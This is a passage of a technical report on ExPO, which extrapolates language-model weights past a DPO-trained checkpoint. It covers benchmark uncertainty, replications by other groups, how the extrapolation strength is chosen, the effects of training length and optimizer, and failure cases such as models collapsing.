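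The published scores are enough to estimate part of the uncertainty. A raw win rate p is the mean of 805 judge probabilities, so its standard error is at most √(p(1 − p)/805). This limit is 0.7 points for a win rate of 4%, 1.2 for 13% and 1.5 for 25%. *AlphaPO* reports similar standard errors, between 1.25 and 1.47 points, for the AlpacaEval win rates of several 7- and 8-billion-parameter models.

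The next table applies the formula to length-controlled win rates. The results are only approximate because these win rates come from a regression rather than a plain mean. The calculation also treats the two models' errors as independent. Both models answer the same instructions, so some of the error should cancel, and the true values are probably smaller.

| Comparison | Difference in points | Estimated standard error |
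|---|---|---|
| 20% run, before and after ExPO | 8.4 | 1.9 |
| 20% run after ExPO and full run without it | 4.0 | 2.0 |
| 20% run and full run, both after ExPO | 1.1 | 2.0 |
| tulu2-70b, before and after ExPO | 4.5 | 2.1 |
| zephyr-7b-beta, before and after ExPO | 0.8 | 1.7 |
| internlm2-1.8b, before and after ExPO | 0.3 | 1.0 |

The improvement of the 20% run is far too large to be benchmark noise. Its lead over the full run is about two standard errors, which is fair evidence but not conclusive, and that estimate doesn't include variation between training runs with the same settings. There is no good evidence that the extrapolated 20% run beats the extrapolated full run. Based on these figures, anyone who wants the best model, however much training it takes, has little reason to stop early.

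Several of the finished models gained too little for their individual results to mean much, but it is more convincing that all twelve length-controlled scores rose. If extrapolation did nothing and each score were equally likely to rise or fall, the chance of twelve rises would be 1 in 4,096. The true chance would be higher because several models come from the same developers and so are not fully independent. Even so, ExPO very probably raises scores on this benchmark, typically by a couple of points.

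Two laboratories' scores for the same model can differ by as much as the gain from ExPO. In He, Yuan and Gu (2024), *Accelerated Preference Optimization for Large Language Model Alignment*, the comparison with Snorkel's released model implies that the model has a length-controlled win rate of 26.4% without extrapolation. Zheng and colleagues measured 24.0% for the same model and reached 26.4% only with ExPO. They used the same sampling settings before and after extrapolation, so their own comparison is fair, but comparing an ExPO score from one paper with a baseline from another is likely to mislead.

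The results also depend on GPT-4, and a larger sample would not change that. GPT-4 models judged both AlpacaEval and MT-Bench, and GPT-4 also supplied the labels for the zephyr training runs. If GPT-4's judgments favor qualities that people don't value, DPO will have trained the model toward some of them, extrapolation will strengthen them, and the benchmarks will score the result as an improvement. The length correction removes one known bias of this kind. Having human raters blindly compare even one model before and after ExPO would be a better test for the others.

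### Tests by other groups

Independent work on preference training gives some support to extrapolation, but none of it repeats the ExPO experiments directly. The closest is by He and colleagues, who train Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2 in several rounds of DPO. After each round they extrapolate, so the next round starts from a model moved further in the direction of the last change. The idea comes from Nesterov's momentum, a standard way to speed up optimization by continuing partly in the direction of the previous step.

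Their theory shows how the effect accumulates over rounds of training. After three rounds of ordinary iterative DPO, the reward learned in each round has a weight of 1 in the final model. With extrapolation, the weights become 1 + α + α² for the first round, 1 + α for the second and 1 for the last, or 1.75, 1.5 and 1 when α = 0.5. The last round keeps a weight of 1 because their method returns the model from before the final extrapolation. They describe ExPO as the special case with a single round, but ExPO keeps the extrapolated model, and it extrapolates weights, while their step is defined for output probabilities.

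After three rounds, their model had a length-controlled win rate of 31.7%, 1.8 points above ordinary iterative DPO. That gap is smaller than the estimated standard error of the difference between two such scores, which is about 2.3 points. After two rounds, its raw win rate was 37.5%, almost the same as the 37.7% that iterative DPO reached after three, and its answers were noticeably shorter. This fits the ExPO result that extrapolation can replace part of a training run.

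ExPO's original justification assumes that an aligned model lies between a weaker model and a stronger one, and He and colleagues also object that no theory supports this. Their objection is a fair criticism of the 2024 derivation, but it doesn't affect the measurements, and the first-order argument doesn't need the assumption.

*PEO* (Liu, 2025), a single-author report on work in progress, tests extrapolated weights themselves. Liu starts from one SFT model and trains two copies with DPO, one on comparisons of helpfulness and the other on comparisons of harmlessness. Liu then averages the two sets of weights and adds multiples of both weight differences, choosing the multiples on held-out prompts. The experiments cover Llama 1 7B, Llama 3 8B, Gemma 2B and Mistral 7B.

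Compared with the weighted average alone, which Liu calls DPO-Soup, extrapolation increased the helpfulness score on all five sets of test prompts for every model, 20 cases in total. It also improved harmlessness in 18 of them, and both exceptions were Llama models on the same prompt set. Some changes were very large. For Llama 1 on AlpacaEval prompts, the helpfulness score was 0.30 for the SFT model, 3.01 for the average and 13.11 after extrapolation.

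These scores come from a reward model and a cost model that accompany BeaverTails, the dataset that also provided the training pairs. A gain more than three times as large as DPO's could mean much better answers, or that the search found answers the reward model overrates. Liu doesn't compare the method with ExPO applied to a single DPO model, so the results don't show whether two directions work better than one. They do show that moving past the trained weights can raise reward scores on prompts that weren't used to choose the move.

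Other results are less direct. Lin and colleagues report gains from extrapolating along the step from a pretrained model to its SFT successor, but Zheng and colleagues found in 2024 that extrapolating along the same kind of step lowered a Mistral model's score on their reward measure. *Flexible Realignment of Language Models* (2025) extrapolates output probabilities instead of weights and found no MT-Bench gain for a Qwen2-7B model. At the equivalent of α = 1, the extrapolated model scored 8.51 on the first turn and 7.06 on the second, compared with 8.56 and 7.39 for the aligned model.

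The name EXPO can confuse searches for further replications. *Explicit Preference Optimization* (2025) uses it for a new training objective that competes with DPO and IPO, so its results have no bearing on model extrapolation.

Newer models would allow a much better test than was possible in 2024. *Answering in the User's Variety* (2026), a study of how models respond to different varieties of a language, lists public checkpoints after SFT, after DPO and at the end of training for Tülu 3 8B, for OLMo 2 models of 1 to 32 billion parameters, and for OLMo 3 7B and OLMo 3.1 32B. Researchers could use these to extrapolate the DPO step and the later reinforcement learning step separately, on models from one developer and with current judges. No ExPO test on any of them appears to have been published, so the evidence for gains on finished chat models still comes mainly from models released in 2023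 and 2024.

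## How the extrapolation strength is chosen

The first-order argument predicts that a small enough step past θ1 will help, but it doesn't give a value for α. Zheng and colleagues find one by trial. For each candidate value they:

1. compute θ1 + αΔθ and save the result as a model;
2. have this model answer 1,000 UltraFeedback instructions held out from training;
3. score the answers with RM-Mistral-7B, an open reward model, and take the average;
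4. keep the α with the highest average.

For a 7-billion-parameter model, each trial takes only minutes on one graphics card. The trials use the same sampling settings as the later AlpacaEval test, including small penalties on tokens that have already appeared, which discourage repetition. Since repetition can be an early sign that α is too high, a developer who plans to run the model without these penalties should also search without them.

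For each of the twelve released models, four or five values of α between 0.1 and 0.5 were tried. The best value was 0.5 for seven of them: the three tulu2 models, the three internlm2 models and starling-7b-beta. Since 0.5 was the highest value tried, the reward for these seven may peak at a higher α, and the gains in the previous section may understate how much ExPO can improve them. Trying one or two higher values per model would have settled this. The best α was 0.3 for zephyr-7b-alpha, snorkel-7b and llama3-8b-iter, 0.2 for starling-7b-alpha and 0.1 for zephyr-7b-beta.

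The runs that stopped early needed a wider search, because their best α could be well below or far above 1. Zheng and colleagues narrowed the range by binary search, then tried a grid of values inside it.

### Why less training allows a larger multiple

The table gives the best α for each zephyr DPO run. The 5% run and the lists of values tried come from the 2024 version of the paper. The last column is the total multiple γ times the number of training steps.

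| Share of full run | Steps | Values tried | Best α | γ | γ × steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 24 | 5, 10, 20, 25, 30 | 25 | 26 | 624 |
| 10% | 48 | 2, 5, 7, 8, 9, 10 | 8 | 9 | 432 |
| 20% | 96 | 1, 2, 2.5, 3 | 2.5 | 3.5 | 336 |
| 40% | 191 | 0.2, 0.4, 0.5, 0.6 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 287 |
| 100% | 478 | 0.1, 0.2, 0.3, 0.4, 0.5 | 0.3 | 1.3 | 621 |

α falls mostly because it is measured in multiples of Δθ. A shorter run produces a shorter Δθ, so it takes a larger multiple to reach the same distance from θ0. If every training step moved the weights equally far in the same direction, the last column would give that distance in training steps. The column varies by a factor of 2.2, while γ varies by a factor of 20, so the five searches ended at broadly similar distances from the starting checkpoint.

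Real training steps don't all move the weights in the same direction, so the weight difference tends to grow more slowly than the number of steps. *You Only Need Minimal RLVR Training* (2026) measured this in a reinforcement learning run on a 1.5-billion-parameter mathematics model. A linear projection from the first 75 steps to step 500 gave a weight change 2.7 times as long as the real one. If DPO behaves similarly, the short runs in the table went further from θ0 than the last column implies.

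The 40% run has the lowest figure in that column. Its answers became much longer even at very small α, which limited how far its weights could be extrapolated. The best α also depends on the training data and the optimizer settings, as described in the next section.

The useful range of α also narrows within a single run of reinforcement learning on mathematics. *RISE* (Li, Yavuz and Joty, 2026) extrapolated successive checkpoints of a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 model and tested them on the 2024 AIME, a competition exam. At step 50, α = 1 raised accuracy by 7.3 percentage points, but at step 100 it lowered accuracy by 15 points. By step 200, even α = 0.5 lowered accuracy by 7.7 points. Values up to 0.2 did not lower accuracy at any checkpoint tested, and they added 2 to 4 points at steps 100 to 200.

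One method uses the extrapolated model as a teacher during training, so it needs a strength at every stage. The strength starts at α = 0.2 and decreases linearly to zero. With this schedule, an 8-billion-parameter model averaged 62.5% on six mathematics benchmarks, compared with 61.8% with a constant α of 0.2. The 0.7-point difference is small, but repeated runs of a closely related version varied by only about 0.2 points.

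### Predicted and measured rewards

As α increases from zero, the reward of the zephyr runs rises to a peak, then falls sharply as answers become uncontrollably long. At the peak, answers already typically average 500 to 600 tokens, compared with 319 for the preferred answers in the UltraFeedback training data. A later section on the method's failures covers cases in which the model stops producing usable text.

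The table below uses the published rewards to check how far the first-order approximation holds. On the AlpacaEval instructions, the mean reward is 3.42 at θ0. A straight line through the rewards at θ0 and θ1 predicts a reward of 3.42 + (1 + α)(reward at θ1 − 3.42) for the extrapolated model. The predictions are this report's own calculations. The last column gives the measured gain over θ1 as a share of the predicted gain.

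| Share of full run | α | Reward at θ1 | Predicted at θ2 | Measured at θ2 | Share of predicted gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 8 | 3.97 | 8.4 | 6.57 | 59% |
| 20% | 2.5 | 4.70 | 7.9 | 6.95 | 70% |
| 40% | 0.5 | 5.77 | 6.9 | 6.75 | 83% |
| 100% | 0.3 | 6.16 | 7.0 | 6.52 | 44% |

The line correctly predicts that reward will rise in all four cases, but it overestimates every gain. It also predicts that the 10% run will end up best, when in fact the 20% run did. The full run has the smallest α, so the linear approximation should be most accurate there, yet the run made less than half of the predicted gain. Its reward had evidently begun to level off before training ended, so the average slope from θ0 to θ1 was much steeper than the slope beyond θ1.

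Some shortfall from the line is inevitable, because the search picks the α at which reward stops rising. On the UltraFeedback instructions used for the search, where the mean reward at θ0 is 2.97, a parabola matches the measured rewards much better than a line does. A parabola that passes through the rewards at θ0 and θ1 and peaks at the chosen α gives 5.92, 5.83, 5.59 and 5.81 for the four runs, from shortest to longest, compared with measured rewards of 5.82, 6.08, 5.80 and 5.81. The parabola needs the best α as an input, so this isn't a prediction, but it shows that flattening can account for most of the gap between the line and the measurements.

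The parabola is also inaccurate past the peak. For the 20% run, it gives a reward of 5.30 at α = 4, above the aligned checkpoint's 4.37, but the actual model at α = 4 was worse than the aligned checkpoint. Overshooting the best α therefore does more harm than stopping short of it by the same amount.

### Selection by a proxy

ExPO aims to make a model's answers more preferred, and α is chosen using a reward model, which is itself a model of preference. The search could therefore favour the α that best exploits the reward model's mistakes. If the benchmark's judge makes the same mistakes, exploiting them will also raise the benchmark score.

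RM-Mistral-7B isn't an independent judge, though Zheng and colleagues reply that it had no part in training the models they tested. Its model card on Hugging Face lists 267,416 comparisons from UltraFeedback in its training data, so it shares a source of preferences with the zephyr runs and with the benchmarks' GPT-4 judges. The card lists no held-out portion of UltraFeedback, so the reward model may have trained on other models' answers to the same instructions used in the search.

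In their second reply, they compare ExPO with further training on the 1,000 search examples. That training is very short, and it gives the baseline more data without the advantage at issue, which is being able to choose among candidates. A closer comparison would be to train several ordinary models with different settings and keep the one with the highest reward. The 2024 paper includes something similar. Higher learning rates and extra passes through the data raised the 20% run's reward somewhat, but none of these models reached the reward that ExPO achieved with the default settings.

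Choosing one number from five candidates also gives the search very little room to exploit the reward model. If all five were equally good and their errors independent, the winner's measured score would exceed its true value by about 1.2 standard errors on average. That could matter for the full run, whose reward rose by only 0.15 on the search instructions, but would hardly matter for the 20% run, whose reward rose by 1.71.

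There is no sign that the chosen strengths suit only the instructions used to search for them. In every run, reward rose more on the AlpacaEval instructions (by 2.60, 2.25, 0.98 and 0.36) than on the search instructions (by 2.23, 1.71, 0.50 and 0.15).

A bias that the reward model shares with GPT-4, the AlpacaEval 2.0 judge, is harder to rule out. After extrapolation, the 10%, 40% and 100% runs have almost identical rewards on the search instructions and almost identical raw win rates on AlpacaEval 2.0, but their length-controlled win rates differ by up to 3.9 points. The reward model therefore seems to track GPT-4's uncorrected preferences, including its bias towards long answers. Three runs are too few to establish this, and 3.9 points is only about two standard errors. If it is true, the search will tend to choose a larger α than a search guided by the length-controlled win rate would.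 A developer could guard against this by recording the average answer length for every candidate and rejecting those that gain reward mainly by giving longer answers.

The proxy objection does little to undermine the main result, because tuning a single coefficient can't do much to exploit a reward model and the length-controlled scores still rose. The objection applies more to the exact values of α, which would probably change with a different reward model.

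### Selection by task accuracy

When tasks have known answers, the strength can be chosen without a reward model. In *EpiCoDe*, Tao, Hu and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned four models of 1.5 to 7 billion parameters on Chinese legal questions, school mathematics and logical reasoning. They trained each model for two passes through the data, then extrapolated along the change in weights from the end of the first pass to the end of the second, so their anchor is a checkpoint partway through SFT rather than θ0. They chose the strength by accuracy on a development set and reported results on a separate test set.

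They also repeated the training with ten random seeds for each model and task, which no ExPO experiment has done. Extrapolation alone raised average accuracy by 0.7 to 1.1 percentage points, depending on the model, and improved 102 of the 120 runs. The 18 runs that did not improve all came from the three models other than Llama 3.2, and the average mathematics accuracy of one of those models, a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model, fell slightly. So the strength that scores best on development questions can fail to improve accuracy on new ones, even when answers are checked for correctness instead of scored by a reward model.

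Lin and colleagues, who extrapolate from a pretrained model past its SFT successor, also did not use a reward model. For each base model, they tried five values of α from 0.1 to 0.5 on two SFT checkpoints and kept the value with the highest average benchmark score. They then merged the two extrapolated models, trying nine mixing proportions, for a total of 19 candidates per base model. They used the same benchmarks to select a candidate and to report its results. This matters most for the smallest gain, 0.51 points for a 12-billion-parameter Mistral model, which could easily come from chance variation when picking the highest of 19 scores.

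The best strength varies even between checkpoints of the same model. For Qwen2-7B, two SFT checkpoints with average scores of 67.6 and 68.1 had best values of α = 0.5 and α = 0.1, respectively. At α = 0.5, the first checkpoint's average rose by 3.3 points, but almost all of the net gain came from one of the five benchmarks, the mathematics test GSM8K, where accuracy rose from 41.6% to 58.3%. Two of the other scores fell slightly. Because an average can rise while individual scores fall, a developer choosing α by accuracy should limit how far any single score may drop.

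In reinforcement learning, a developer can also calculate the strength from the training step that the extrapolated model is meant to approximate, as in *Linear Dynamics in the RLVR Training of Large Language Models* (2026).

### A separate strength for each layer

ExPO multiplies every weight change by the same α, although layers may differ in how much extrapolation they tolerate. Zheng and colleagues suggested in 2024 that later work could search for a separate α for each module. No published experiment appears to have done this for a preference-trained model, but research on related methods gives some reason to think it could help.

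One reason comes from a mathematical analysis in *MAGIC* (2025), a paper on merging models. When the weight change in one layer grows by a small factor, the effect passes through all the later layers, each of which transforms it differently, so the same factor can change performance a lot in one layer and very little in another. *MAGIC* also found that each layer's sensitivity was similar across tasks. If that holds for preference training, a developer might be able to measure the sensitivities once and reuse them.

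*LARA* (2026) added small trainable modules to a frozen model, either in six layers or in a single middle layer, trained them, and then multiplied their contribution by values of γ from 0 to 3 without retraining. As γ rose from 0 to 1, perplexity moved steadily from the frozen model's value to the trained model's in both versions. Past 1, the six-layer version abruptly became unstable, while the single-layer version got worse gradually. *LARA* does not fully explain this difference, but suggests that the effect may accumulate across layers. If so, the strongest safe α for the whole network might be lower than any one layer could tolerate by itself.

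A developer could also set limits from the weights alone, with no scoring of answers. *Denser ≠ Better* (2026) describes a rule of this kind for moving a trained model partway back toward its base model to reduce forgetting. For each weight matrix it computes a drift

d = ‖σ(W₁) − σ(W₀)‖ / ‖σ(W₀)‖

where W₀ and W₁ are the matrix before and after training and σ lists its singular values, which measure how strongly the matrix stretches inputs in different directions. A budget for this drift can then help to set how much of the change each matrix keeps. The rule covers only interpolation, but the same budget could cap α matrix by matrix. Whether a cap on drift would protect the quality of answers past θ1 is untested.

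Searching directly for a separate strength for each layer would be much harder than finding a single α. Five candidate values and 32 layers give about 2 × 10²² combinations, so a developer would need an optimizer instead of a grid search. The proxy objection would also apply again, because a search over 32 coefficients has far more room to exploit a reward model's errors than a choice among five values, and it begins to resemble training against the reward model. A per-layer method would therefore need a stricter test than ExPO has had, with a final judge that was not used in the search or trained on the same preferences.

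## How the training run affects the extrapolation direction

Tuning α only changes how far the model moves along Δθ, so it cannot correct a bad direction. Because extrapolation amplifies unwanted changes along with wanted ones, the result depends on how much of Δθ improves the answers and how much makes them longer, adds heavier formatting or reflects noise from particular training batches.

As an invented example, suppose that training improves the quality of answers by u and increases their length by v, and that the score at total multiple γ is γu + γv − 0.5(γv)². Extra length raises the score at first, then lowers it. The score is highest at γ = (u + v)/v², where it equals 0.5(1 + u/v)².

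| Run | u | v | Score at θ1 | Best α | Best score on the line |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| balanced | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.38 | 9 | 2.00 |
| length-heavy | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.68 | 0.56 | 0.78 |

The model learned the same amount about quality in both runs. The length-heavy run's aligned checkpoint scores higher, but its peak is much lower because the peak depends only on the ratio of u to v. The score at θ1 also depends on how far training went, so ranking two directions by that score can put them in the wrong order.

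### A run that saw length first

In the published version of their paper, Zheng and colleagues produced this reversal in a real model. They sorted the preference pairs by the difference in length between the two answers, put the largest gaps first, and trained for 10% of the usual steps. Preferred answers in this dataset are on average only 42 tokens longer than rejected ones, so the pairs at the front were far from typical. The table compares this run's mean rewards on the UltraFeedback instructions with those of the ordinary 10% run.

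| Order of the pairs | Reward at θ0 | Reward at θ1 | Best α | Reward after ExPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ordinary | 2.97 | 3.59 | 8.0 | 5.82 |
| largest length gaps first | 2.97 | 4.62 | 0.2 | 4.69 |

The sorted run produced a much better aligned checkpoint than the ordinary run, but the ordinary run scored higher after extrapolation. In the same number of training steps, the sorted run gained 1.65 points over the starting checkpoint and the ordinary run gained 0.62. Extrapolation then added 0.07 points to the sorted run and 2.23 to the ordinary one, for total gains of 1.72 and 2.85. A developer who extrapolated only the better of the two aligned checkpoints would therefore have ended up with the weaker model.

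A reward model bias towards long answers is unlikely to explain this result, because it should favour the sorted run, which ranked last after extrapolation. It is less clear whether length alone caused the result. Pairs with a large length gap may also differ from other pairs in topic or in how easy the two answers are to tell apart. Sorting by another property, such as the gap in quality ratings, would have been a useful control.

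### Longer training, larger steps and other optimizers

If extrapolation simply moves the weights further, more training or larger steps might have the same effect. Zheng and colleagues tested this on the 20% run, which normally uses one pass through its data, the AdamW optimizer, and a learning rate of 5 × 10⁻⁷. They trained for two and three passes, raised the learning rate, and replaced AdamW with AdaGrad or RMSprop.

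In the 2024 experiments, extra passes over the training data and higher learning rates made the aligned checkpoint somewhat better but the extrapolation direction worse. Extrapolating from these checkpoints reached a lower maximum reward than with the default settings. The extrapolated models' answers also grew longer at small values of α, with little gain in reward. Zheng and colleagues attribute this to overfitting, in which the model learns shortcuts from its training data, such as writing longer answers.

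The optimizer made a larger difference. The table lists those runs with the others from the same starting checkpoint, ordered by reward before extrapolation.

| Run | Reward at θ1 | Reward after ExPO | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% of steps | 3.13 | 4.79 | 1.66 |
| 20%, AdaGrad | 3.42 | 6.25 | 2.83 |
| 10% | 3.59 | 5.82 | 2.23 |
| 20%, AdamW (default) | 4.37 | 6.08 | 1.71 |
| 10%, largest length gaps first | 4.62 | 4.69 | 0.07 |
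| 20%, RMSprop | 4.88 | 5.08 | 0.20 |
| 40% | 5.30 | 5.80 | 0.50 |
| 100% | 5.66 | 5.81 | 0.15 |

AdaGrad produced the weakest of the three 20% models and the best extrapolated model in the table. RMSprop did the opposite. Across all eight runs, the rank correlation between the two reward columns is −0.17, so the reward at θ1 barely predicts how good the extrapolated model will be. The 5% run shows that a weak checkpoint isn't an advantage in itself.

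AdaGrad's update rule may explain both its low reward at θ1 and its good extrapolation direction. RMSprop divides each weight's step by the recent size of its gradients, and AdamW does the same but adds momentum, which carries over part of the earlier steps. AdaGrad divides by the accumulated size of all gradients since the start, so its steps keep shrinking. With gradients of constant size and a fixed learning rate, 96 AdaGrad steps add up to only about 18 full-sized ones. The short move still combines information from 96 batches, and the errors of individual batches may have largely cancelled out. If so, AdamW with a lower learning rate should also give a good direction. The experiments included only higher learning rates, so this remains untested.

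These results support the claim that extrapolating differs from training longer or with larger steps, at least for this model. Without ExPO, training for 40% or 100% of the steps gave a lower reward than the 6.08 that the 20% run reached with ExPO. The evidence for the finer comparisons is weaker because Zheng and colleagues tried only a handful of settings, changed one at a time and ran each once. AdaGrad's lead of 0.17 over AdamW could easily be chance, but RMSprop's deficit of a full point is less likely to be.

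The experiments also didn't vary β, which was 0.01 in every run. Lowering β is the closest alternative to extrapolation because it also lets a model move further from θ0. Without runs at several values of β, the experiments can't show that ordinary tuning would fail to match ExPO.

The same reward model chose α and supplied the final scores in these ablations. *From Lists to Emojis* (2025) reports that biased examples making up less than 1% of the training data can give a reward model a significant bias towards particular formats, which alignment algorithms then exploit. Length bias is common enough that *Beyond Excess and Deficiency* (Bu, Huo and colleagues, 2025) proposes an adaptive correction for it. Scores from one reward model are probably enough to establish a gap as large as that between RMSprop and AdamW, but they can't show that people would like AdaGrad's answers best. Length-controlled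 win rates for the three optimizers would be much more informative.

### Why a shorter run can point in a better direction

After extrapolation, the 20% run had a higher reward and length-controlled win rate than the shorter and longer runs. Zheng and colleagues conjecture that very short runs use too little data to give an accurate direction, while in longer runs the model starts to learn shortcuts, especially writing longer responses.

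A simple statistical model makes the first half of the conjecture plausible. If each step is a constant useful move plus independent noise, the useful part of Δθ grows in proportion to the number of steps, while the noise grows only with the square root of that number. Training for 20% of the steps instead of 5% would then double the signal-to-noise ratio. The extrapolated rewards do rise over that range.

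The claim that DPO normally learns length late is more doubtful. The 40% run's answers lengthened sharply at small α, which shows that its direction had a large length component. The sorted run shows that too much length spoils a direction. Neither result establishes that DPO normally learns length late, and other research suggests that it learns such features early.

Im and Li (2024), in *Understanding the Learning Dynamics of Alignment with Human Feedback*, studied which preferences DPO learns first. They trained Llama 2 7B to answer yes or no when asked whether it would say a statement, using 500 statements that fit a persona and 500 that did not. They called a persona more distinguishable if the model's internal representations of the two groups were further apart. Their theory predicts that the weights change faster for more distinguishable preferences, and the training loss did fall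 faster for them. When the model learned two personas at once, it first learned the one that made up more of the combined update. They trained only the final layer and did not test length. But length is easy to distinguish, so by this account a model should learn it early in training.

Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) made a more direct measurement in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*. They trained Pythia models of 1 to 6.9 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts, then measured how well the length of an answer predicted its implicit reward, the log ratio between its probabilities under the trained and starting models. Length explained more of the variation in models that had moved less from their starting point, and more in the smallest model than in the larger ones. This result fits poorly with the idea that early directions are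 good because they are free of length bias, although length's absolute effect can still grow while its share of the variation falls.

### Hard pairs and a weakening penalty

Another possibility is that later training concentrates on pairs that the model cannot learn well. In *Principled Data Selection for Alignment*, Gao, Li and colleagues (2025) used almost the same setup as Zheng and colleagues, with a Mistral 7B SFT model, UltraFeedback and β = 0.01. For each of 300 held-out pairs, they first recorded the training step after which a model reliably distinguished the preferred answer from the rejected one, using 40 runs across four models. The order in which pairs were learned was very consistent, even with different training data and random seeds.

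They then ranked the training pairs by difficulty, using the loss of models that had not trained on them, and ran DPO on the easiest half. The Mistral model trained this way had a length-controlled win rate of 27.1%, compared with 15.1% after DPO on all the data. Swapping the labels of the hardest pairs did not prevent the harm they caused, so mislabelling was probably not the main reason for it. Changing the learning rate did not prevent or delay the decline.

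Apart from the sorted one, the ExPO runs did not present easy pairs first, but DPO can create a similar effect. It scales the update for each pair by σ(−m), where m is the margin by which the model already prefers the right answer. This factor falls from 0.5 at the start to 0.12 once m reaches 2, so hard pairs gradually make up more of each update as the model learns the easy ones. The change may be slow, since the factor is still 0.40 at m = 0.4, the margin at which Gao and colleagues counted a pair as learned.

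On this account, early directions can still make answers longer. Training on the easy half raised the Mistral model's raw win rate to 28.9%, above its length-controlled win rate, whereas with ordinary DPO the raw rate was below the length-controlled one. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their method tends to favour longer answers. An early direction may therefore make answers much longer and still be better, because it contains more of everything that the model can learn reliably.

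The useful amount of training probably depends on the model. On a smaller dataset, a Qwen 2.5 model with 3 billion parameters did best when trained on the easiest 64% of the pairs, while one with 14 billion did best on the easiest 81%. If extrapolation directions follow the same pattern, training for 20% of the steps is not a general rule, and larger models may need longer runs.

Pang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter*, reached a similar result with a measure of difficulty that is easier to compute. They counted a pair as harder when its two answers had closer quality ratings. They trained Llama 3 8B on 5,000 pairs from each of three difficulty levels, and DPO worked best on the easiest pairs. The hardest pairs became useful when the model was trained to imitate their preferred answers, as in SFT. So the problem may be how DPO uses hard pairs, not the pairs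 themselves. Whether ending a run with SFT on those pairs would also improve its extrapolation direction is an open question.

DPO's restraint on the model also weakens as training proceeds. Let ρ be the log ratio between the trained and starting probabilities of the preferred answer, minus the same log ratio for the rejected answer. Near the start, where ρ is close to zero, the DPO loss is approximately

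log 2 − (β/2) E[ρ] + (β²/8) E[ρ²]

The middle term pushes the two answers apart, and the last one limits how far the model moves. Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) point out in *Mitigating Reward Over-optimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms with Importance Sampling* that the last term acts like a KL penalty only if the answers come from the current model. With a fixed dataset, it does so near θ0 but stops doing so as the model moves away. Training can then raise the probability of answers unlike any in the data, for which there are no preference labels. In a small example with four possible actions, the gradients of this term and the true KL penalty nearly agreed when β was large but could point in opposing directions when β was small.

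In summarisation experiments with a 3-billion-parameter Llama model and β = 0.01, most of the methods compared peaked after 30–40% of the data and then got worse. Rafailov and colleagues found that most of their loosely constrained runs peaked within the first quarter of a pass through the data. *KL Penalty Control via Perturbation for Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) describes this rise and fall in performance as common among methods of this kind. If a run continues past its peak, Δθ also includes the weight changes made while performance was falling.

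In the zephyr runs, reward was still rising between 40% and 100% of the steps rather than declining, so the summarisation results can't be assumed to apply to them. But those results do make the choice of β = 0.01 more important, because with a stronger penalty the advantage of a short run might shrink or disappear.

### Style as well as length

Length is the easiest shortcut to measure, but there are others. In *The Anatomy of Alignment*, Ferrao, van der Lende and colleagues (2025) looked for them by training a small adapter on UltraFeedback with SimPO while keeping the language model frozen. The adapter could only strengthen or weaken features from a sparse autoencoder, a tool that splits a model's internal activity into many components that people can often label. An automated classifier then sorted the features into groups, including style (such as punctuation and lists) and alignment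 (such as honesty and safety).

For Gemma 2 2B, switching off the adapter's changes to style features raised the training loss from 2.58 to 5.12, while switching off its changes to alignment features raised it only to 2.63. The difference was smaller in the 9B model, where the loss rose from 2.46 to 3.21 for style features and to 2.67 for alignment features. Much of the adapter's reduction in loss on this dataset evidently comes from changes in presentation.

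The adapter intervened at a single layer and is an extreme case, so full DPO training may rely less on style. The resulting models wrote such poor answers that the larger one's length-controlled win rate fell from 34.71% to 0.20%. Ferrao and colleagues suspect that, without a KL penalty, the adapter pushed style features so far that they overwrote the content. When they retrained it without access to those features, the win rate recovered only to 5.57%. Extrapolating a style-heavy Δθ carries a similar risk, and correcting for length alone would not reveal it.

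To test whether early or late training gives the better direction, a developer could take the fully trained model and extrapolate it once along its own Δθ and once along the Δθ of the 20% run, scaled to the same norm. If the second model scored higher, the shorter run would have the better direction at that point, not just more room to improve. No such comparison appears to have been published for preference training. Extrapolating along only the difference between the two Δθ vectors would isolate what the longer run learned beyond the shorter one and show whether it mainly learned to produce longer responses.

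## Failures and lost abilities

Extrapolation makes a model worse if the step is too long, if the two checkpoints come from separate training runs, or if the training damaged an ability that matters. The first two problems usually show up as a lower reward score. The third is harder to notice, because the reward can rise while the model gets worse at mathematics or another skill.

### Steps that are too large

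SFT moves the weights much further than preference training does, about 28 times as far for zephyr-7b. Extrapolating the SFT step with α = 0.1 would move the weights nearly three times as far as the whole DPO step, and α = 0.5 would move them almost 14 times as far. The first-order argument relies on small moves, so it gives little reason to expect either extrapolation to work.

In 2024, Zheng and colleagues extrapolated the step from the pretrained Mistral 7B to its first official instruct version, using values of α from 0.1 to 0.5, and this lowered the reward. The published version of their paper reports that extrapolating from a pretrained model past its SFT successor usually brings no gain and can make the model collapse, for example by never ending its answer. A chat model learns largely from SFT to end an answer by producing a special marker token, so distorting the SFT step could plausibly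 break this behavior.

The 2024 explanation was that SFT doesn't directly optimise for preference. That can't be the whole explanation, because people generally prefer an SFT model's answers to those of a pretrained model that may not answer at all. Testing a much smaller α would help to separate the effect of the training objective from that of distance. With zephyr's distances, α = 0.01 on the SFT step would move the weights 28% as far as the DPO step did, about the same as ExPO moves many finished models. If the reward still didn't rise, distance would not be the main problem. No such test appears to have been published.

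A model can also move too far during preference training. In *Iterative Length-Regularized Direct Preference Optimization*, Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2024) trained Storm-7B with three rounds of DPO and a penalty on long answers. In the second and third rounds, the current model wrote new pairs of answers, and a reward model chose the better answer in each pair. The length-controlled win rate rose from 17.7% to 50.5%, well above that of any of the twelve released models in the ExPO tests, even after extrapolation. But Zheng and colleagues report that Storm-7B collapses when extrapolated with α = 0.1.

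Starling-7b-beta began from the same OpenChat model as Storm-7B and improved at α = 0.5, so the starting checkpoint does not explain Storm-7B's collapse. Repeated rounds of DPO are not enough to cause a collapse either, since snorkel-7b and llama3-8b-iter both improved at α = 0.3. Storm-7B may have moved unusually far from OpenChat during training. In each round, DPO penalized departure from the previous round's result instead of from OpenChat, so the penalty reset to zero twice. The learning rate was also ten times that of the zephyr runs, although Liu and colleagues trained low-rank adapters, which usually need higher rates.

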